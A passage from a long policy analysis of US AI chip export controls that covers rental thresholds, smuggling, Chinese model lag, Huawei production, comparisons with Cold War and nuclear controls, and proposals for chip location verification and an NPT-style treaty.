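Fewer of Nvidia's newer chips are needed to reach the threshold, about 330 in the case of the B200. Even so, 758 H100s are few by the standards of AI companies. At full rated speed, they would need more than four years to perform the 10^26 operations at which the Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights.

The German company might put 400 H100s in each of two data centres. Each site would have a TPP of about 6.3 million, well below the threshold, but together they would have 12.7 million. The rule adds the two figures if the sites are linked, meaning they share work and data over a network as if they were one site. The computer controls of the 1990s had no such provision for clusters.

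The Chinese company could still rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators. This would be a poor way to train one large model, because the chips would have to exchange results constantly over long distances. It would work much better for running a finished model, since each site can serve different users. The threshold therefore makes sense for BIS's stated aim in the rule, which was to hinder the training of advanced models.

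Under the rule, the German company may also need a licence if it starts with European customers and later switches its chips to a Chinese one, even if someone else bought the chips originally. The rule still covers American chips when they are put into a foreign-made server. But the licence requirement depends on what the companies involved know about their customers, including who owns them. Like any catch-all control, it is therefore weakest against a customer who hides behind another company.

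An exemption covers recommendation systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. These systems need many chips, and the exemption protects a large legitimate business. It also gives customers a reason to describe other work as recommendations.

If the data centre were in Malaysia, the seller would need a licence whatever the customers' nationality. The rule adds this requirement for Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS says have "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. There is some reason to worry about this exemption, since Hao Global, one of the companies in the smuggling cases, was a Texas company.

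A data centre that already provides this much computing power to Chinese companies has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS cannot block its chips because they have already been delivered. Under the rule, however, an operator without a licence may "face future export restrictions". This threat is serious only for a company that expects to buy new chips. SemiAnalysis had already counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled since the rule came out.

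Morrison Foerster points out that the rule also contains "contestable" claims about whether some earlier arrangements with Chinese customers were legal. Operators who relied on BIS's 2009 and 2014 advice are likely to dispute those claims.

The same rule makes it harder for chip factories to show that an order from an unfamiliar designer does not need a licence. It also formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule, which the administration had stopped enforcing eighteen months earlier, but keeps the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. The repeal removes the planned control on model weights, so anyone abroad who legally rents enough chips for a model can still receive its weights without the licence that the Biden administration had wanted to require.

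### Proposals in Beijing and Washington

On 16 October 2026 China proposed its own controls, which would restrict the export of 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would cover a company that installs a restricted model abroad, but not one that lets foreigners use the model through a website or app. China proposed to leave this remote access unrestricted a month before the United States restricted remote access to chips. China is trying to keep control of the models themselves, and foreigners who use a model through an app do not get a copy of it. The United States is trying to limit access to computing power, and a company that rents American chips gets nearly all the benefits of owning them.

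The draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, and would simplify licences for open-source exports. China's commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. But while the government prepares the final list, companies must already register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

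The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 on 13 January 2026 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit authority over remote use of controlled chips. The Senate had not voted on its version by the summer, according to Gear Live (2026). The bill would still be useful to BIS after the November rule, because it would let the agency regulate the rental of chips as well as their delivery to the data centre. On 3 December Congress was also considering stricter chip controls in its annual defence bill. The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026) reported that legislators were waiting to see whether the president would support the controls.

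## Whether the chip controls have worked and what the earlier cases imply

The United States changed its chip rules so often between 2022 and 2026 that nobody can really test them as a single policy. Their purpose changed less: the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wanted to slow China's development of frontier AI models. An assessment can therefore start with how far behind those models are.

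### How far behind Chinese models are

Chinese models are usually less than a year behind the best American ones. The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. Every model to lead that index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated by then. CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind the best American models.

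The answer depends heavily on who picks the tests. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 matched American models that were only two months old. CAISI's figure is more trustworthy because it committed to its tests in advance and used some that are not public. V4 scored 97 per cent on one set of mathematics problems, where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100. But on CAISI's private software test, V4 scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

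The same thing happened in July with Kimi K3, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot. K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 was significantly worse than the most recent leading models at cyber tasks.

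Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) nevertheless concluded that the gap between the top American and Chinese models had "closed almost completely". The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) gives the remaining difference as 2.7 per cent. That is compatible with an eight-month lag, because when the best models get nearly everything right on a test, an older or weaker one can score almost as well.

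None of these figures isolates the effect of the controls. Epoch AI's comparison begins in 2023, after the first rules, so it has no earlier gap to compare with. The Stanford index puts private AI investment at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, so a gap of some months would be unsurprising even without the controls. However, Chinese developers train their models on the output of American ones, which narrows the gap whatever chips they have.

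### China's share of the world's computing power

The controls directly target the number of chips China can get, so estimates of its computing power come closer to measuring their effect. These estimates differ mainly in what they count. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) covers chips that Chinese companies own, while Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises a later estimate based on customs records and Chinese production. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries to include all the computing power Chinese companies can use, wherever it is.

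| Source | What it counts | China's share of the world total |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, April 2026 | Chips owned by Chinese companies at the end of 2025, leaving out smuggled and rented ones | Just over 5% |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | AI computing power that has ended up in China since 2022, including Chinese-made chips | About 10% |
| ChinaTalk | Chinese-made, imported, smuggled and rented chips | About an eighth |

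Smuggling affects these totals substantially, since Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's computing power. Renting could matter even more. ChinaTalk's total is equivalent to about 2.8 million Nvidia H100 chips (likely range 1.8 million to 4.8 million). *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Chinese companies could be renting anything from 670,000 to 9 million H100 equivalents. The top of that range is about three times ChinaTalk's whole estimate, and nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much China actually rents.

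A small share could also reflect weak demand. China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, and they might have bought fewer chips than the American firms even without the controls. But they were trying to buy more than they got. In spring 2025, just before the United States stopped sales of the H20, IFP counted pending orders for 1.3 million of them, worth more than $16 billion, from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. Those orders would have more than doubled China's stock of H20s. The controls therefore reduced China's computing power in 2025, at least until the Chinese government began discouraging purchases that summer.

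### Huawei's chips and Nvidia's lost sales

Chinese factories have not made up the difference. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's most powerful AI chip, the Ascend 950, calculates about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Because Nvidia's chips are much faster, Huawei's would have less than 4 per cent as much computing power in total, equivalent to 880,000 H100s against Nvidia's 23 million.

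Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which the United States restricted in December 2024. Its best chip of 2025 still depended on stockpiled foreign parts, which Epoch AI assumes will run out in 2026. Chinese companies have begun making high-bandwidth memory, but only enough for about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips. Half of those 1.5 million use slower memory instead. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

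This is the clearest evidence that the controls have had an effect, because without them Huawei would fairly clearly have kept ordering from TSMC and Samsung. The forecast for 2028 is less certain, since it depends on how quickly Chinese memory makers improve. Outsiders have misjudged Chinese manufacturing before, as with SMIC's 7-nanometre chip.

People who argue that the controls backfired usually cite Nvidia's lost sales. AP's *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said the company had held about 95 per cent of the Chinese market before the controls. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) puts Nvidia's share of shipments in the first half of 2026 at 34 per cent and Huawei's at 28 per cent. Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China in those six months, 44 per cent fewer than a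 year earlier, while Huawei's shipments rose from just over 300,000 to 572,000.

These figures count weak and strong chips equally, and they presumably miss smuggled chips. They also cannot separate the effects of American restrictions from those of China's pressure on companies to buy domestic chips. Nvidia has hardly suffered overall. *Nvidia rules out Huang's return, forms export compliance panel* (Tao and Chi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reported that Nvidia's quarterly revenue had risen by 103 per cent.

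### What Chinese laboratories say about shortages

IFP quotes the head of DeepSeek as saying that money was never the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that DeepSeek lost time when it tried to train its next model on Huawei chips, and that it still ran most of its service on Western hardware.

Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. Unnamed sources told Reuters that the company expects this interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind their competitors. That would be only slightly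 worse than the eight-month gap CAISI had already measured in spring.

Laboratories know best what they lack, but they also have reasons to complain. A company that blames a chip shortage for a late model avoids blaming its engineers, and it may hope for more help from Beijing. Moonshot's figure is also a forecast of the effect of a complete cut-off, which the November 2026 rule does not impose.

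Economists could estimate the effect of the bans on trade with Russia by comparing banned goods with others that crossed the same border. They have no such comparison for Chinese AI, because the controls, China's industrial policy and the American investment boom all affected the same few companies at once. The evidence supports a fairly confident claim that the controls left China with less computing power than it would otherwise have bought, but a much weaker claim that this delayed its laboratories by several months.

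### The argument from CoCom

In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Lind and Mastanduno draw mostly discouraging lessons from the Cold War embargo. They expect controls to keep expanding, because China deliberately mixes its civilian and military industries and because American politicians compete to look tough on China. A former Biden official told them, "Every day I fought a battle to restrict the size of the yard." As the list of controlled items grows, officials must judge more licence applications and allies stand to lose more trade.

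Allies have much more at stake than they did under CoCom. The Soviet bloc accounted for at most 10 per cent of CoCom members' trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. China can also retaliate, since it supplies most of the world's gallium, germanium and several other critical minerals. Lind and Mastanduno note that the United States reportedly allowed H20 sales again in August 2025 in exchange for easier access to such minerals. Once a government trades away a security control, its allies may wonder why they should bear its cost.

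Lind and Mastanduno's most original point is that buyers differ in how well they use foreign technology. The Soviet Union acquired a great deal of Western technology and used it badly. Chinese companies adopted foreign solar technology and came to supply about 80 per cent of the world's solar cell exports, and they have done much the same with lithium-ion batteries. Lind and Mastanduno suspect that Chinese engineers may even be learning to write more efficient software because they are short of chips.

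But if China makes such good use of technology, each chip it fails to get sets it back more than the lack of a machine tool set back the Soviet Union. The skill that will help China adapt is also a reason for the United States to want to slow it. The point about efficient software is weaker than it looks too, because American laboratories can copy published techniques and run them on many more chips. The argument about allies is harder to answer, because Japan and the Netherlands went along within ten months but only for a narrow set of machines.

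### MTOPS and TPP compared

In *H200*, an essay republished during the dispute over that chip, James Lewis argues that the United States is repeating the mistake it made with computers in the 1990s. Buyers got round the MTOPS limits by combining weaker chips, and the limits kept becoming obsolete as chips improved. He expects the same to happen to the total processing performance (TPP) limits on AI chips.

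| | MTOPS | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| What officials rate | A whole computer | A single chip |
| How they calculate it | Theoretical speed of each processing element, adjusted for the length of its numbers, then combined | Theoretical speed multiplied by bit length |
| What the formula leaves out | How quickly the machine moves data and fetches it from memory | Memory speed and the connection between chips |
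| Main limit for civilian buyers in China | 7,000 in 1995, raised in steps to 190,000 in 2002 | 4,800 since 2022, with case-by-case approval below 21,000 since January 2026 |

Lewis is right about the formula. The US audit office complained in 2000 that MTOPS did not account for memory, yet BIS left memory speed out of its limits for AI chips until January 2026, which let Nvidia design the H20.

He is partly right about combining chips. The 1.3 million H20s that Chinese companies had ordered would have had the same total TPP as about 195,000 H100s (1.3 million × 2,368 ÷ 15,824). BIS's supercomputer rule was meant to prevent such combinations, but it depended on what the exporter knew.

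Obsolescence affects AI chip controls differently from the computer controls of the 1990s. The computing needed for a given weapons task did not grow over that decade, but training a frontier model takes more every year. A fixed limit of 4,800 therefore leaves buyers further behind the best chips each year, unless someone else sells them better ones. Nvidia's H100 was at about three times the limit. According to Epoch AI's figures, the newer B300 is at more than eleven times the limit (13,500 trillion operations per second × 4 bits = 54,000).

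Huawei's Ascend 950 has a TPP of about 8,000, so China can already produce a chip well above the American limit. Under the logic of the 1990s, that would justify raising the limit. But the legal test for foreign availability, which IFP quotes, also requires that the buyer be able to get the foreign product "in sufficient quantities", and Huawei makes far too few chips to meet that requirement.

Lewis gives other examples. When the United States blocked satellite exports, European companies built their own components and advertised their satellites as free of American controls. When it refused to sell Turkey drones, Turkey developed cheaper ones and became a competitor. Lewis concludes that the United States should try to capture the Chinese market for AI chips.

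However, drones and satellite parts were much easier to make than advanced chips. Lewis names the designs of military jet engine components as one of the few successes of export controls, and there the know-how to build the components was what mattered. Chip manufacturing looks more like that case. His remedy also depends on a willing customer, and when Trump approved H200 sales to China, Chinese regulators delayed their companies' purchases.

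### The case for the controls

Defenders of the controls accept much of this record but blame how the government ran the policy. IFP points to the H800, which China could buy legally for almost seven months, and to the leak that let Huawei stock up on memory. It wants the White House to set up a technical team to anticipate such gaps. It also argues that Chinese firms would probably have developed powerful models much more quickly with full access to the best American chips. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire argues for keeping the controls because Huawei cannot catch up with Nvidia.

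They also worry that the government might loosen the controls. When Trump suggested selling China a version of Nvidia's Blackwell chip with 30 to 50 per cent of its performance removed, IFP calculated that the reduced chip would still have 12 to 17 times the computing power of the H20.

Blaming enforcement can excuse any result. Governments were also slow and understaffed in dealing with Pakistan and Iraq. BIS will probably still be a small agency under pressure from exporters next year, so people should judge the controls by the enforcement they are likely to get.

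Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) goes further and calls the whole focus on hardware outdated. Developers can now improve models with better algorithms and synthetic data, and the paper says countries also benefit from using smaller models widely. It concedes that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power. This limit still matters because a laboratory with both better algorithms and chips will usually beat one that has only the algorithms.

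Defenders of the chip controls still have to explain why a lead of a few months matters. Delay helped in Argentina and Brazil because both countries later joined the non-proliferation system. The value of a short lead in AI depends on whether the United States uses it well, such as by finding and fixing security holes with a new model before a Chinese model can find them.

### Where the nuclear comparison holds

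The small number of suppliers favours the chip controls. Pakistan could look for inverters in a dozen or more countries, but only one company makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. Having so few suppliers also means that a policy can fail if a single government changes its mind, as the American government did over the H200.

Chips are small enough to hide in a shoebox, and Lind and Mastanduno quote reporting that smugglers could move enough of them for a supercomputer. Large data centres are much harder to hide, and Epoch AI has been able to estimate that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre. But knowing about a site in China doesn't help BIS much, because BIS cannot close it.

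The quantities needed are more encouraging for AI chip controls. Iraq copied a power supply after buying about 40 of them, and a missile factory needs only a few cheap chips for each missile. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of AI chips, according to Epoch AI, so smuggling a few hundred does not defeat the control.

Chips also lose their value quickly, whereas a milling machine that Iraq bought in 1985 was still useful in 1990. The computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. A stock of smuggled chips equal to 10 per cent of one year's sales would equal only 4 per cent of sales the next year and less than 2 per cent the year after. To keep up, the buyer has to keep smuggling, which gives investigators more chances to catch it. This growth also makes delays in imposing controls more damaging. The nuclear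 suppliers took about 16 years to agree on a dual-use list, but even the seven months or so of legal H800 sales was a long time in this market.

The older cases offer little guidance on rented computing, because nobody could rent a centrifuge plant remotely. A Chinese company that rents chips this way avoids customs checks altogether. However, the owner can end the service later, whereas nobody could take back a machine tool once it was in Baghdad. Moonshot's fears about losing its overseas computing power suggest that this gives the United States some influence.

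Software is the weakest point, as it was with encryption. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which found increasingly sophisticated methods of distillation, the training of one model on another's output. Chip controls cannot stop distillation, and they cannot stop anyone from downloading published model weights. According to Epoch AI, the best models with published weights have been about four months behind the best private ones since January 2026. China still needs chips, though, to run any model for millions of users.

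The chip controls differ from nuclear controls most in their aim. Nuclear controls were meant to keep a country from ever having a bomb, so a permanent refusal made sense. The chip controls are meant to preserve a lead, and a Chinese laboratory that is eight months behind will have today's American capabilities in about eight months. CoCom's defenders also measured its success by the time gained, though in years rather than months.

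### Checking where a chip is

The smuggling cases have made verifying chips' locations the most popular remedy in Washington. IFP favours estimating distance from a signal's travel time. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server times the reply. Signals cover about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 6 milliseconds, the chip can be no more than 600 kilometres away. If the server is in Singapore, the chip may be in Malaysia but cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away.

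A smuggler can make a chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem nearer. Forwarding the question to China and back would add a delay that the server would detect. The dummy servers in the $2.5 billion smuggling case would also have failed the check, because they had no key. IFP says the method needs no new hardware and reveals only the country a chip is in.

This check has limits. A slow reply may only mean a slow network, and a chip that never replies may be broken, stolen or in a building its owner keeps offline, so inspectors would still have to visit in person. A smuggler who managed to copy the secret key could answer from anywhere. Even a perfect check would not reveal who was renting the chip.

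Congress has been considering the idea since May 2025, when members introduced the Chip Security Act. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department a year to require some security mechanism on exported chips. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that location signals are only one option and that the department could choose "periodic" inspections instead. Rehman, a blogger without legal training, rightly objects that a company can prepare for inspectors if it knows when they are coming.

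The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia belongs to the association, but its representatives privately told Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who sponsors the bill, that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not comment, and Foster said the company had put nothing in writing. The bill is one of three on chip security that senators may add to the annual defence bill. On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee signalled support for a group of stricter chip measures, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

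### Hardware that proves how it is used

Officials in the 1990s could visit a computer in China without learning what it had been calculating. A chip that kept a reliable record of its work would solve that problem. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit outlined one such scheme in 2023. While a model is training, the chips occasionally store a fingerprint of its weights. The developer later gives an inspector a record of the training, and the inspector reruns a few randomly chosen parts of it. If the results do not match the fingerprints, the developer has lied about what the chips were doing.

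Part of the technology exists. Nvidia's H100 can produce a signed report on its identity and the software that controls it, a feature meant for customers who process confidential data on rented machines. A full record of the chip's use would require much more, and still seems to be at the research stage.

The main objection is that the owner has physical possession of the chip, so a government with good laboratories could spend months extracting the key from one and then forge records. Companies would also worry about inspectors learning how they train their models. Even accurate records would show only that a model was large or had been trained in a certain way, not whether an army later used it.

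### Looser rules for verifiable chips

Chip companies have little reason to build any of this because, as IFP notes, they profit indirectly from chips that end up with smugglers. IFP therefore proposes loosening export rules for chips that can prove their location and tightening them for chips that cannot in countries where smuggling is common. The abandoned Diffusion Rule included a small version of this idea by making location checks a condition of one kind of bulk approval.

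This approach would suit companies in Malaysia or the Emirates that want chips for ordinary business and are tired of suspicion. It is less likely to appeal to China, whose regulators were already questioning Nvidia about possible security flaws in the H20. Foreign manufacturers have few untracked chips to sell for now, but they might start advertising them, as European satellite makers once advertised products free of American parts. The reward would also be hard to withdraw, because the exporter could not recall a million chips already shipped if someone broke the location check.

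### A treaty modelled on non-proliferation

Some proposals go beyond trade controls and call for an agreement like the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Under the NPT, countries without nuclear weapons accept inspections and in return can trade in civil nuclear technology. In an AI version, countries would declare their large data centres and let inspectors check them. Suppliers would sell the items on a trigger list (advanced chips, high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking machines) only to countries that accepted inspection. No such treaty exists, but *How to Catch a GPU* studies how governments could verify an agreement on AI.

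Very few factories make advanced chips, so inspectors could count them from the start, which is one advantage chips have over uranium. Iraq had nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that inspectors knew nothing about.

Checking what the chips do would be much harder. An inspector can measure how enriched a sample of uranium is, but a data centre that recommends videos looks the same from the outside as one that trains a frontier model. Without records from the chips, inspectors could miss as much as they did in Iraq before 1991.

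Slow negotiation is also a problem. Suppliers took three years to agree on what the NPT's phrase "especially designed or prepared" covered. At the present rate of growth, the computing power of chips sold each quarter would increase about sixteenfold in that time.

The politics would be harder than the engineering. The NPT let five countries keep their nuclear weapons, while the rest were expected to do without. India resented this, and so did France, even though it was one of the five. China has no reason to accept inspections that would preserve an American lead. Any treaty it might sign would have to put limits and inspectors in American data centres too, which would require the United States to give up the lead that its export controls are meant to protect.
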